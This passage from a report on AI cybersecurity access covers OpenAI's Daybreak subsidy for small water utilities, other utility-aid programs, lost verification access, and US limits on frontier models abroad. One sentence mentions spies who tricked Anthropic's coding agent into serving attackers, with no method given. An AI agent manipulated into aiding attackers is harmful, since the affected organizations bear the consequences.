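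The announcement doesn't specify how much of the $1 billion is for computing and how much is for human help, which makes the sum hard to judge. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, 91% of which serve fewer than 10,000 people, according to the University of Chicago Cyber Policy Initiative's *Hunting Viruses in Your Water System* (2026). If OpenAI spent the whole sum on those roughly 45,500 small systems, each would get about $22,000. That would pay for a lot of scanning, but not for a full-time employee to act on the results.

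There is little evidence of uptake. OpenAI said in September that 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were already using Daybreak, but its examples were security companies, defense organizations and law enforcement, and the figure predates the subsidy. OpenAI also held a meeting of utilities that together serve more than half of the US population, which suggests that many were large. By early December, OpenAI had apparently not published how much of the $1 billion organizations had used.

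Help seems to reach small utilities slowly. The Water Watch Center, a separate program that the DEF CON hacker conference's volunteer program and the National Rural Water Association launched on 7 August, connects them with companies that monitor networks and respond to attacks. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 systems in 26 states had contacted the center by late November. That is about 0.2% of the small systems, in a year when foreign hackers had attacked their sector. The center was new, so the number may grow quickly.

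Another program spends less but provides more hands-on help. Accenture, the security company Dragos and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, are putting $10 million into free help for up to 500 utilities, according to Greig. That is about $20,000 each if all 500 take part. Accenture will install the tools and help the utilities learn to use them.

Individuals can also lose access they already had, as some Daybreak Blue users did in August when OpenAI corrected an error in its verification process. The company apologized and invited them to reapply, but according to its help page, verification decisions can't be appealed. In a forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reports having access for more than a month before being found ineligible on the second check. The thread doesn't show which decision was right. Large customers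 may deal with OpenAI directly over verification, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software alone probably has nobody to ask.

### Countries and firms without access

Some organizations have the skill to use the strongest models but can't get them. Project Glasswing at first invited only US firms, according to *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) by Banco de España, Spain's central bank. The bank argues that containing the risk will take close international coordination because firms in different countries are so interconnected.

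In June the US government limited access further. Its order led Anthropic to switch off two models, and then, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only as a US preview for a limited group of partners (eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026)). The government had to approve each customer first, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

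These limits eased fairly quickly. Anthropic restored international access to the more widely used of its two models on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, with tighter safeguards. By 10 August OpenAI was offering a GPT-5.6 model to approved Daybreak users and no longer mentioned a US-only condition. But the limits may have done lasting damage to trust. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

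They also extend Murphy and Stone's argument to whole countries, and place a state cut off from frontier models on the trailing edge. This is too pessimistic for a country with skilled defenders, because they can still use open-weight models. The country loses its head start but has the same models as attackers who rely on downloads. It is at a disadvantage mainly against attackers with access to closed models, such as the spies who tricked Anthropic's coding agent. Its citizens also receive the fixes that Apple or Microsoft make with AI. The greater loss is to its own software makers and to government systems that no foreign supplier maintains.

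Poorer countries have fewer of these alternatives, because an open-weight model is of little use without people to run it. OpenAI's help may also reach them last. In April OpenAI promised to extend access over time to "trusted democratic allies and partners", and in September it planned to offer the subsidy in the United States first and then in partner countries. A country that is not a partner would depend mostly on patches from its suppliers, and the IMF expects its banks to install them late.
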